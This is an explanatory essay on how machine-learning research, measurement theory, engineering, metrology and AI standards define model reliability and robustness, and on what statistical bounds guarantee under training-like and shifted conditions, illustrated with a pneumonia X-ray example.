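# How machine-learning papers define reliability, and whether they test it under training-like or different conditions

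## What reliability means and what a test can repeat

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program works out its own rules from examples. The finished program is called a model, and a reliable model is usually one whose performance is consistent or stable. Researchers differ in whether they mean consistent across repeated questions, new patients, other hospitals or later years.

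Imagine two papers, each about a model that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. One team trained its model on patients from a single hospital and found that it did about as well on other patients from that hospital. The other team tested its model at a hospital that had supplied none of its data and found that the performance held up there. Both teams call their model "reliable" in the abstract. A doctor who wants to install one of these models in a third hospital learns something different from each paper, but has to read past the abstract to see which conditions each team tested.

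During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until the model's answers match the known answers for a collection of examples, the training data. A model can score well on those examples by coming close to memorising them, so researchers also score it on examples kept out of training, the test set. They usually create the two sets by splitting one pool of data at random. If the data come from a hospital, for example, most of the patients go to training and the rest to testing.

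A data source's distribution is how often each kind of input and each correct answer occurs in it. At one hospital, for example, a tenth of the X-rays may show pneumonia, most patients may be over sixty, and every image may come from the same make of scanner. Splitting a pool of data at random gives both parts the same distribution, apart from chance differences. Conditions are training-like when new inputs come from the same source as the training data and are drawn in the same way. Using data from another hospital or a later year, or rewording an instruction, changes the conditions.

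Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it is later used on. It can affect the inputs alone, as when the new hospital has younger patients, or the link between inputs and answers, as when its doctors use a different criterion to diagnose pneumonia. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) give the example of a lender that trains a loan-default model on customers in one country and uses it in another. They point out that almost every prediction task involves some shift, because the data come from the past and the predictions concern the future.

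One of their less obvious examples is a lender that learns who repays only among the applicants whose loans it approved. If a developer splits those records at random, the test set matches the training set but misrepresents the people who will apply. In one lending study that Coston and colleagues cite, disparities in the model's predictions looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Training-like conditions can therefore differ from the conditions of use as early as the first day.

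### Four kinds of repetition

A tester can give a model the same input several times. Many image classifiers do fixed arithmetic and return the same answer every time, so the tester learns very little from their run-to-run consistency. A language model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so it may answer a repeated question differently.

A tester can also give the model new inputs from the same source as the training data, as the first hospital team did. The score will still vary a little between batches of patients because chance decides who lands in each batch, and it will vary less with larger batches. When the inputs come from a different source, as in the second team's test, real differences between the hospitals also affect the score.

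A tester can also repeat the training. A training recipe commonly includes random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. Retraining variation is how much results differ between models trained with the same recipe but different random choices. Models with equal scores can still differ on individual cases. If two models each get a yes-or-no diagnosis wrong for 10 of the same 100 patients, they may agree on every patient, because they are wrong about the same 10, or disagree on as many as 20, because their errors don't overlap.

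| What the tester repeats | What stays fixed | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same input | The model and the input | Does this model give the same result twice? |
| Fresh inputs from the same source | The model and the source | Does performance hold for more cases like those in training? |
| Inputs from a changed source | The model | Does performance hold at another hospital, or next year? |
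| The training | The recipe and the data | Would another model from this recipe do as well? |

A good result in one row does not logically guarantee a good result in another. An image model whose outputs never contradict each other may still fail at a new hospital. Five models trained the same way may score alike at the first hospital but differently on a second hospital's scanner. A tester will notice this only by combining two rows and testing all five models at the second hospital.

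### Reliability in measurement

Researchers in educational and psychological testing were arguing about the word long before machine learning took it up. For them reliability is freedom from random error. Classical test theory, the field's older statistical framework, treats a person's observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E, where the true score is the average that the person would get over endless repetitions of the test. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people:

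Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

A reliability coefficient depends on both the test and the group of people taking it. If true differences between students account for 80 units of variance and error for 20, the reliability is 0.80. In a more uniform class, where the variance in true scores is only 20 units, the same test has a reliability of 0.50, even though the error variance is unchanged.

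The definition of reliability also depends on what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability broadly as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure, and add that no definition of a replication is universally correct. The investigator decides which conditions may vary, based on what the scores are for. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether applicants to a degree programme would keep their rank order with different questions, possibly on another day. The investigator can test this directly by giving the same people two versions of the exam on two occasions and correlating the results. Coefficient alpha, a popular statistic, is based on how well the questions within one sitting agree, so it leaves out day-to-day variation. Reporting alpha instead would make the error look too small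 and the reliability too high.

A team makes the same kind of substitution when it tests its model on held-out patients from one hospital but writes as if it had tested hospitals in general. Lee and Harris observe that investigators often choose a statistic without thinking seriously about what it treats as a replication, and so make assumptions about replications whether they mean to or not. They also show that coefficients from item response theory, a framework that models the chance of a right answer to each question, should be higher than classical ones, other things being equal, because the framework in effect holds the questions fixed across replications. Results tend to look better when a tester allows less to vary.

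Writers on measurement have disagreed about how much should vary between the measurements being compared. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability narrowly, as the agreement between two efforts to measure one trait "through maximally similar methods". They treat agreement through maximally different methods as validity, the quality of measuring what one set out to measure. The difference is a matter of degree. Correlating two halves of a test is a little closer to validity than giving the whole test twice in quick succession, because the two halves contain different questions.

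An old data set in their paper shows how far apart the two ends can be. In 1934 Kelley and Krey measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren, using both ratings by other pupils and a word-association test. The ratings were fairly reliable, with coefficients from 0.74 to 0.89, but the correlation between the two methods for the same trait was only 0.10 to 0.16. These low correlations were partly due to noise in the association test, whose own reliabilities were between 0.28 and 0.42. Under classical theory, that much noise would limit the correlations to roughly 0.5 to 0.6 even if both methods captured the same trait perfectly, and the actual figures are far lower.

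Drost (2011), in *Validity and Reliability in Social Science Research*, a guide for novice researchers, defines reliability broadly, as the extent to which measurements repeat when different people make them, on different occasions, under different conditions and with alternative instruments for the same thing. Drost adds a proviso from an earlier textbook that these should be conditions in which one ought to get basically the same result. Somebody has to decide which conditions qualify, such as whether a pneumonia model trained only on adults should do equally well on children.

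The test at the new hospital is a test of reliability by Drost's definition, but closer to a test of validity by Campbell and Fiske's. Coston and colleagues apply Drost's wording to predictive algorithms. They list distribution shift as a threat to reliability, but elsewhere in the paper they treat the gap between performance in development and in deployment as a threat to validity. They acknowledge that their categories overlap.

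These ideas are harder to apply to machine learning because a model can be treated as either an instrument or an examinee. As an instrument, it measures patients, and it is reliable if it gives a patient the same reading again. As an examinee, it takes the test set as its exam, and it is reliable if it earns the same score again. Defining reliability as consistency of performance treats the model as an examinee. Scores can agree even when readings differ, as they do for the pair of models with equal scores and different errors.

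### Reliability in engineering

Engineers use the word in a sense closer to everyday speech. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The interval may be calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and the conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability* as a measure, defines R(t1, t2) as the probability that the item performs as required from time t1 to time t2 under the given conditions. Engineers usually assume that the item works at the start. When the interval begins at zero, they write R(t), the probability that it runs without failure until time t.

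This definition differs from the measurement definition in two ways. It requires the item to perform "as required", so a machine that consistently does the wrong thing is unreliable. It also concerns unbroken runs of success, whereas a test score is an average. If a model is right on 99 percent of cases and its errors are independent, it has about a 37 percent chance of getting 100 cases in a row right (0.99^100).

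The engineering definition requires someone to state the conditions, but they need not resemble those of the design or the workshop. A pump may have a reliability of 0.95 over a thousand hours in clean water and a much lower one in sand, and both figures are correct. A trained model does not wear out as a pump does. Its parameters stay fixed unless someone retrains it, so its performance declines because the patients, scanners or diagnostic habits around it have changed. An engineering claim about a model's reliability therefore depends mostly on the "given conditions" it specifies.

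### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, avoids this disagreement by using two terms, repeatability and reproducibility. Its international vocabulary, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), defines precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Reproducibility is precision under a reproducibility condition, which includes different locations, operators and measuring systems.

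Intermediate precision falls between repeatability and reproducibility. The procedure and location stay the same, but the measurements are repeated over a longer period, and the operators or calibrations may change. In the hospital example, the first team's test is near repeatability and the second team's is near reproducibility. A third test, at the first hospital a year later and after it had bought a new scanner, would fall in the middle.

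Two notes that JCGM attaches to these labels are more useful than the labels themselves. The first says that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only relative to a specified set of conditions, so the description "the same conditions" is incomplete unless it lists them. The second says that a specification of intermediate or reproducibility conditions should give, as far as practical, both what changed and what did not. "Tested at another hospital" would fail that standard because it leaves out whether the second hospital used the same scanner, served similar patients or labelled its images in the same way.

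Outside metrology, "reproducibility" often means that other researchers can follow a published description and get the same results. For a machine-learning paper, this may not involve a change of hospital. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2017) gives the history of what its subtitle calls a "confused terminology". Metrology's vocabulary is also under revision, and the draft of a new edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* went to ballot in April 2026.

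### Consistent and wrong

Outside engineering, most of these definitions allow an instrument to be reliable but wrong. Drost gives the example of a bathroom scale that always reads 10 pounds too heavy. It is reliable by the measurement definition because its readings agree with one another. Averaging many weighings cancels random error, such as misreading the dial, but does not remove the 10-pound error. Repeated weighing on the same scale will never reveal that error, though someone who already knows about it can subtract it.

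JCGM defines trueness as the closeness of the long-run average to a reference value, and precision as the closeness of repeated measurements to one another. The faulty scale has good precision and poor trueness. Lee and Harris write that bias can lower validity but does not lower reliability. If an analyst includes differences in bias between people in the calculation, those differences should count as part of the true-score variance, which raises the reliability coefficient.

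To judge whether a model is reliable, one has to ask what is consistent and across which conditions. A useless pneumonia model that answers "healthy" for every patient gives the same output on every run, at every hospital and after every retraining. But its accuracy varies with the share of patients who have pneumonia. It is right 95 percent of the time where 5 percent of patients have the disease, and 70 percent of the time where 30 percent do. Accuracy can also be consistent but poor, as when a model scores 60 percent at each of five hospitals.

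Even a careful test can miss errors that are in the labels used to score the model. Coston and colleagues discuss models that courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers cannot observe all crime, so they train these models on re-arrests, but arrest rates differ by race even for offences that racial groups commit at about the same rate. Such a model may predict re-arrest accurately across years and districts but predict crime quite inaccurately. Testing it on new cases from the same records, or from another court that also uses re-arrest as its measure, would not reveal the error.

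## How papers and standards use the word

Nearly 15,000 AI papers from 2021 used "reliability" or "reliable" in the title or abstract, according to *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023). The paper, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, examines whether scientists and policymakers mean the same thing by words such as "reliability", "safety" and "bias". The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 such terms and found at least one in 322,209 papers, or 14 percent. Almost all the terms came from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

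*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), a conference version of the study, found that reliability appeared in the most papers in 2021 (14,812) and accountability in the fewest (276). The most common pair was reliability and robustness, which appeared together in 4,500 papers. Six terms appeared in the policy guidance of all five countries examined (Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), but reliability was not one of them.

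The team read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term. More than half of the 50 reliability papers fitted NIST's definition, which matches the engineers' definition almost word for word, including the phrase "given conditions". Most of these papers used the word to vouch for a method, in phrases such as "our method produces reliable results". About a third meant the reliability of something other than AI, such as a tunnel-boring machine that a model helps run. The rest proposed ways to make AI systems more reliable or mentioned the word in passing.

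The line between AI and non-AI uses of "reliability" is not always clear. Probasco and colleagues class "the reliability of COVID-19 detection" as a non-AI use, yet one of their sample titles concerns detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which researchers often do with a model. Another sample title ranks classifier-scoring statistics by reliability, so the word there describes the statistics rather than a model or machine.

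Readers can also learn little about testing from a match with NIST's definition, because testing at one familiar hospital and testing at ten new ones both count as "given conditions". The two pneumonia teams would therefore be in the same half of the sample. The sample is only 50 papers, about a third of one percent of that year's total, and heavily cited papers like these may use words differently from the rest. Probasco and colleagues don't claim that the sample is fully representative.

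### What health researchers measure

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) examined the measurements in medical studies, not only the abstracts. From 4,347 records, it kept 71 studies in which people judged the reliability of language models' answers. Twenty-six were clinical, for example on support for diagnosis, and 45 concerned public health, for example patient education. All appeared between 2023 and July 2025, and all but one tested ChatGPT.

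The reviewers treated reliability as whatever qualities the human judges used to decide whether to trust a model, rather than starting from a definition. They grouped those qualities into six: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. They listed 56 of the 71 studies (79 percent) under accuracy and only 13 (18 percent) under consistency. Eight of those 13 tested run-to-run consistency by comparing a model's answers to the same question asked more than once. Six, including one of those eight, checked whether an answer contradicted itself.

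Most studies of reliability in this collection therefore did not measure consistency. For example, three doctors could rate a chatbot's answers for accuracy once, on a five-point scale, and the result would count as a reliability score, even though it measured only how good the answers were on that occasion.

None of the six qualities corresponds to a test under changed conditions. Only one study listed sensitivity to question wording as a limitation. The studies also used labels inconsistently. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others, and five studies did not define what they scored. Yang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on context and that a universal standard would fit it badly. They call for domain-specific frameworks with stated definitions.

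Their method probably makes the meaning of "reliability" look looser than it is. They counted every quality that the judges scored, so a study that distinguished accuracy from reliability could still add to the total for accuracy. They also left out studies that used only automatic scoring, which makes it easy to repeat a question thousands of times.

Neither the Georgetown team nor Yang and colleagues counted how many papers test under training-like conditions, changed conditions or both, so their figures don't show which practice is more common. They do show that the word "reliability" alone is a poor guide to how a paper tested it.

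### Definitions that name their conditions

Some papers do specify the conditions, but their definitions differ. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (Wu, Li and Bouvry, 2023) gives one of the narrowest, defining reliability as "consistent performance under known, standard conditions". It uses "robustness" for normal functioning across a broad range of situations, including unexpected ones, and "generalizability" for how far the results of training carry over to a broader context. By these definitions, the first pneumonia team, which stayed at one hospital, would have shown reliability, and the second, which went to a new one, would have shown robustness or generalizability.

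"Known, standard conditions" differ from training-like ones. A developer may know that a rural clinic will use the developer's model with an old scanner, even though the training data included no images from such a scanner. Whether that clinic is "standard" depends on who decides, and Wu and colleagues do not say who should.

*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), a governance scheme for clinical research and other regulated work, describes a reliable system as one that performs consistently "across different environments, data sources, and use conditions" and stays stable "under real-world and stress conditions". Its checklist for developers includes tests with missing data, unusual cases and deliberately misleading inputs, tests on data from other periods or population groups, and a trial run in real conditions before full release.

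One item on the checklist, cross-validation, does not match the definition. It repeatedly splits a single pool of data into training and test parts and averages the scores, so the test conditions are training-like. A developer could tick that item under "reliability" without testing in a second environment.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, write about systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. They note that reliability has no standard definition and offer two. A technical system is reliable if it delivers the required performance for a defined period "under specified operational conditions". For an AI system, reliability concerns consistent performance "over time and under varying conditions". They see little difference between the two definitions except in what "performance" means.

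The change from "specified" to "varying" conditions matters more than they acknowledge. If a pump's manufacturer promises performance under varying conditions but gives no range, a buyer cannot tell whether the promise covers sandy water.

The same chapter also uses "reliability" in two ways. To isolate the problems that arise after release, Flehmig and colleagues imagine a system that earned "a perfect reliability score on an adequate dataset" beforehand, which they admit is impossible in practice. They then explain how this system could become unreliable once its surroundings produce inputs unlike those it learned from. Reliability first means a score on a test before release and then the share of tasks the system completes in use, so a system with a perfect score could still fail often after release.

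#### Changes in the mix of familiar situations

Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, want models that "work reliably, even under shifts between the train and test distributions". That sounds as broad as the SMART+ wording, but their mathematics covers a particular kind of shift. They suppose that the training data mix K groups of situations, such as normal driving and slowdowns after an accident. They compute the model's average error within each group and take the worst:

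worst-group error = max over k of E_k[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, f(x; θ) is the output of a model with parameters θ, ℓ is a penalty for a wrong output, and E_k is the average over cases from group k.

Suppose a model makes the right decision in 98 percent of normal driving and 60 percent of accident slowdowns. If 95 percent of the data are normal driving, its overall accuracy is 96.1 percent. On a road where half of the driving is in slowdowns, its overall accuracy falls to 79 percent. The worst-group accuracy is 60 percent in both cases, and no mixture of the two groups can bring the overall accuracy below 60 percent.

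Ghosal and colleagues then add contexts, because the same clue can be useful in one place and misleading in another. When a car in the next lane brakes at a pedestrian crossing, someone may be stepping out behind it, and a self-driving car should stop too. Elsewhere the other car may only be turning, and stopping suddenly could cause a rear-end collision. A model that always copies the other car, or always ignores it, will be wrong in one of these contexts. Ghosal and colleagues therefore take the worst error over every combination of group and context.

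All of these groups and contexts occur in the training data. Ghosal and colleagues say they do not consider extrapolation to new ones, so their definition covers only changes in how often familiar situations occur. It does not cover a road layout absent from the training data. In the hospital example, their measure would cover a change in the share of elderly patients, but not the arrival of children if the training data included none.

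#### Both kinds at once

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) is a catalogue of risks from the auditing firm Eticas. Its reliability category includes incorrect and inconsistent outputs, and failure to keep up "acceptable performance under expected conditions and perturbations". A perturbation is a change to an input, such as a typing error in a question or added noise in an image. An auditor who follows this wording has to test a system under both expected and perturbed conditions. Tran and colleagues' *Plex* (2022), Corso and colleagues (2023) and Rabanser and colleagues (2026) also count performance under both as part of reliability.

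A definition of this kind does not say how to combine the two results. Eticas has applied its method all the way from risk to grade only for privacy and bias, but the privacy example shows how much the choice matters. It uses published results for a version of GPT-4 that had email addresses in its input. The model revealed an address in 0 percent of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51 percent after one example, and 84 percent after three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a system on its worst result because an average would hide that the protection fails under light pressure. If auditors graded reliability the same way, results on disturbed inputs would usually decide the grade, whereas with an average, good results under expected conditions could offset bad ones elsewhere.

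#### Agreement between models, and the gap between two scores

A few authors vary something other than the inputs. Because a hospital may switch from one language model to another, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, call a system reliable if its decisions remain "stable and reproducible when the deployed model changes". They gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, first alone and then with a report of relevant evidence that was the same for every model.

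Entropy was the measure of disagreement between models. It is zero when every model picks the same option and grows as the choices spread out. When the models had the evidence, the median entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.13, and the average share of models with the right answer rose from 0.74 to 0.81. On 11 questions, however, the evidence strengthened a wrong majority. Agreement between models is a kind of consistency that a buyer might care about, but it doesn't show how well any one model would answer another hospital's questions.

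*Improving radiomic model reliability using robust features from perturbations for head-and-neck carcinoma* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) judges reliability partly by the gap between a model's score on its training patients and its score on other patients. The models use measurements from CT scans to predict whether a tumour will spread or return. The score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, and guessing gives 0.5. The team split each of four patient collections, 1,419 patients in total, at random many times, so the test patients resembled the training patients.

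Teng and colleagues altered the images slightly by shifting and rotating them, adding noise and redrawing the tumour's outline, then discarded the measurements that changed too much. With the strictest filter, the average gap between training and test scores shrank from 0.21 to 0.12, which they report as better generalizability. But a model that guessed at random would also have almost no gap, and here the gap shrank because the training score fell from 0.78 to 0.69. The test score was about 0.57 before and after, so the models were no better at predicting outcomes for new patients.

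Their other measure did improve, from 0.65 to 0.91. It is a correlation that equals 1 when a patient gets the same prediction from every altered version of the scan. So the filtered models were much steadier under small changes to the image, though they still predicted only slightly better than chance.

The two pneumonia teams would get different verdicts from these authors:

| Definition | First team: new patients, same hospital | Second team: a new hospital |
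|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reliability | Robustness, unless the new hospital counts as known and standard |
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Too little for reliability | Part of reliability |
| Flehmig and colleagues, for AI systems | Too little for reliability | Part of reliability, if the team also follows the model over time |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Reliability, if the team scores each group of patients separately | Reliability only for groups that also occur in the training data |
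| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | The "expected conditions" part | Depends on whether anyone expected to use the model there |
| Farajiamiri and colleagues | No verdict, because there is only one model | No verdict, for the same reason |
| Teng and colleagues | Reliability, if the score is close to the training score | The same comparison, with patients who differ more |

### Standards and law

The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 of 2022, defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", as quoted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Outline for Form 4*. Because the behaviour must be "intended", a model that is consistently wrong is not reliable. Unlike the engineers' definition, this one doesn't specify a period of time or the conditions under which behaviour must be consistent.

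The wording is older than the standard. Electropedia gives the same seven words for the Internet of Things, the network of connected devices, and traces them to ISO/IEC 27000, a 2018 vocabulary for information security. The definition suits conventional software fairly well because designers can write down what the program should do in each case. Nobody can do this for a model that reads X-rays. Its developers know the intended result only for images that someone has already diagnosed, and they have to choose which of those to test.

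The Indian document, an outline for a new standard, adds a "reliability level" that would measure "failure free operation for specified period of time under stated conditions". This would partly fill the gap by restoring the time period and conditions used in engineering. For example, a supplier could state the probability that its model runs for six months without a serious miss when used on adult patients with one make of scanner. A hospital with a different scanner would at least know that the figure did not cover its own equipment.

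Work on such a standard has begun. ISO/IEC (2026) lists TS 25570, a technical specification on the reliability assessment of AI systems, which reached the working-draft stage on 27 May 2026. Its scope includes metrics and a statistical procedure, described in the same words as in the Indian outline, so the two probably belong to one project. At this early stage, the contents may change a good deal before publication.

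NIST's framework takes its definition from a different ISO/IEC document, the trustworthiness vocabulary TS 5723, which uses the engineering definition. Only one of the two ISO/IEC definitions of reliability therefore requires stated conditions, and it does not specify what those conditions should be. Readers interpret it in their own ways. Kandikatla and Radeljić, for instance, cite the NIST framework for the view that reliability stresses robustness and resistance to drift, the gradual decline of a model as its surroundings change.

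The European Union's AI Act states its main requirement in terms other than "reliability". Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include many in healthcare, employment and law enforcement. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises the article as requiring an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle, and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning after release also need safeguards against feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from.

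"Throughout their lifecycle" suggests testing beyond training-like conditions, since a model in service for five years will be used with patients and equipment absent from its original data. But Article 15 gives no metrics or thresholds, so a supplier of pneumonia software cannot learn from it whether to test at one new hospital or at ten. The article leaves such details to technical standards. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by 2025 gave just an overview of methods for neural networks. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and colleagues still described the Act as requiring "appropriate" levels without a method for assessing them.

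### The rival word

In its most useful sense, robustness means maintaining performance under a stated change of conditions. Wu and colleagues use "reliable" for ordinary conditions and "robust" for changed ones, but readers can't assume that other papers do the same, because researchers disagree about the meaning of robustness at least as much as they do about reliability.

Official definitions of reliability differ in the range of circumstances they cover. NIST's definition, which Probasco and colleagues quote, requires a system to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances", while the standard that Tamponi and colleagues discuss requires this under any circumstances. Testing a system at two hospitals might count as testing it under a variety of circumstances. No test could show that a system meets the stricter requirement, though a single failure would show that it doesn't.

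Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) analysed 560 papers, selected from about 100,000 records, for *A.I. Robustness* and found the notion of robustness "ill-defined". They give its general definition as "the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters", which concerns errors in the numbers inside the model. Most of the research they describe concerns the model's inputs instead, and it has two main branches. Adversarial robustness is resistance to tiny changes that an attacker calculates to fool the model. Natural robustness is resistance to changes that arise without an attacker, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

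Related terms also vary in meaning. Tocchetti and colleagues found that "generalisation" can mean doing well in unseen situations or having similar errors in training and testing. The cancer-imaging team measured the difference between those errors. "Performance" can mean accuracy, precision or running time, and in some papers it means robustness itself, which makes it circular to define robustness as stable performance.

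In computer vision, one of the meanings of robustness that Tamponi and colleagues list is performance on held-out test sets. The first pneumonia team used this kind of test, and under Wu and colleagues' definition it would show reliability. So one author may call a model robust for passing the same test that leads another to call a model reliable. In language research, robustness can mean how much word substitution a text can undergo before a program changes its classification. Farajiamiri and colleagues use robustness to mean the share of their 34 models that answer a question correctly.

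Probasco and colleagues noticed that authors usually call a method robust relative to some other method. If one model's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent at a new hospital and another's falls from 90 to 50, the first is more robust, but both may still be too inaccurate for a doctor to use.

Tamponi and colleagues suggest that anyone who calls a system robust should say what has to remain stable and under which changes. They build on the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, who also ask for the domain in which the claim holds and how much loss is tolerable. The pneumonia team could then write that the share of cases its model catches falls by no more than three percentage points when images come from a second make of scanner, for adult patients in ordinary hospital wards. To make that claim, the team first has to measure that share with the original scanner. A robustness figure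 therefore depends on an earlier result under standard conditions, and some authors call that result reliability.

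## What theory guarantees and the case for each kind of test

A test score is an estimate. A pneumonia model that is right about 460 of 500 held-out patients scores 92 percent, but its accuracy over all the patients the hospital could send might be somewhat higher or lower. If the 500 were chosen at random from those patients, statistical theory can bound how large the difference is likely to be. It guarantees much less when later patients come from somewhere else, which is one reason researchers disagree about the conditions a test should use.

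### What a training-like test buys

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a philosophical survey, describe what they call the received view, which comes from statistical learning theory. On this view, a model's reliability is its accuracy on new cases from the distribution that supplied its training data. A tester can estimate that accuracy by drawing fresh cases at random and counting the correct answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the estimate is far off:

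P(|score − accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test cases and ε is the margin of error. The tester chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance of a misleading score, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of two percentage points at 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so the formula gives 3.689 / 0.0008, or 4,612 cases after rounding up. Narrowing the margin to one point takes 18,445 cases, four times as many. Keeping the two-point margin but raising confidence to 99 percent takes only 6,623. At 95 percent confidence, the 500 patients above give a margin of about six points.

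These numbers are conservative because the inequality holds for any accuracy and any sample size. A tester who expects a score near 95 percent and accepts the normal approximation needs only about 460 cases for the same two-point margin.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are drawn independently. If 4,612 X-rays come from 1,000 patients, the model will tend to get several images of the same patient right or wrong together, and the real margin will be wider than two points. The calculation also assumes that the test cases come from the population the claim covers. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that checking statistically whether training and later use share a distribution takes vast data sets. Researchers mostly rely on their knowledge of the field instead.

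Finally, nobody may use the test set to choose the model. Suppose 100 useless models guess at random about the same 100 patients, half of whom have pneumonia. Each has a true accuracy of 50 percent, but the best of them will typically score about 62 percent. Grote and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer can use a test set only once. Yet Freiesleben and Grote describe a common practice in which developers compare several finished models and release the one with the lowest test error. A developer can pay for this with a larger sample. If k models compete, the tester divides δ among them, and the formula becomes:

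n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

With ten models, a two-point margin for all of them takes 7,490 cases.

According to learning theory, a developer can trust the training score without a test set only when choosing from a limited range of rules. Grote and colleagues explain this limit through capacity, which is roughly how much the best-fitting rule changes when the data change slightly. A straight line through a cloud of points barely changes when one point shifts, but a fifth-degree curve can change a lot. Deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI, can fit pure noise very well and then fail on new noise, so a good training score guarantees very little, while a good test score still carries the full guarantee.

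The 95 percent applies to the procedure before the tester draws any cases. Even when tests are done properly, up to one in twenty will be off by more than the margin, and the tester can't tell from a result whether that test is one of them.

### When the conditions change

The guarantee covers only the average over the cases in the test, and, as in the earlier driving example, the average changes with the mix of cases. Suppose the pneumonia model is right about 95 percent of X-rays from the main scanner and 60 percent of those from a portable machine at the bedside. Bedside images make up 5 percent of the test but 40 percent of the work at a new hospital:

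test: 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

new hospital: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 81%

The second figure can be calculated without a new test, provided that the accuracy within each group stays the same. But it is less certain than the first, because a test of 4,612 cases contains only about 231 bedside images, which gives a margin of error of about nine points for that group. An error of nine points there would change the test average by less than half a point, but the new hospital's figure by 3.6 points.

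Similar reasoning gives a limit when nobody has sorted the cases into groups. Let P(x) be the frequency of input x in the test, Q(x) its frequency in use, and e(x) the chance that the model gets x wrong. If Q(x) is never more than B times P(x), then:

error in use = Σ Q(x)e(x) ≤ B × Σ P(x)e(x) = B × test error

In the example, the share of bedside images grows eightfold, so B is 8. The test error is 6.75 percent, which puts the limit at 54 percent, while the actual error is 19 percent. The limit is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which every mistake falls among the images that become more common.

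If the new conditions include inputs that could never have appeared in the test, no value of B is large enough, and the limit no longer applies. For example, a test on adults puts no limit on the model's error for children. If a tenth of the new patients are children, errors on children alone could account for up to ten percentage points of the overall error rate.

Lenders face this problem routinely. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, describe a kind of sample bias in which correct answers follow the same rule everywhere and every input from the training source can also occur where the model will be used. Approved borrowers fit this description because they were all once applicants. The B-fold limit also requires the reverse, that any kind of applicant could appear among the approved borrowers. This requirement fails if a lender always refuses people without a bank account,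 because it then has no records of such people as borrowers.

The limit also requires e(x) to stay the same, so it fails if doctors at the new hospital diagnose pneumonia by a different criterion.

#### A bound for both kinds of change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that covers changes in the inputs and in the right answers, for models that give yes-or-no answers:

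ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

S is the source of the training data, and T is the target where the model will be used. ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of model h in each. H is the set of models the developer could have chosen.

The middle term, half of d, measures how much the inputs differ between the hospitals. Any two models in H disagree on some share of the images at each hospital, and the term is the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of models. If one pair disagrees on 3 percent of images at the first hospital and 11 percent at the second, the term is at least 8 percentage points. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model in H can achieve, adding its error at the first hospital to its error at the second. It is large when no model in H does well at both, perhaps because the hospitals diagnose differently.

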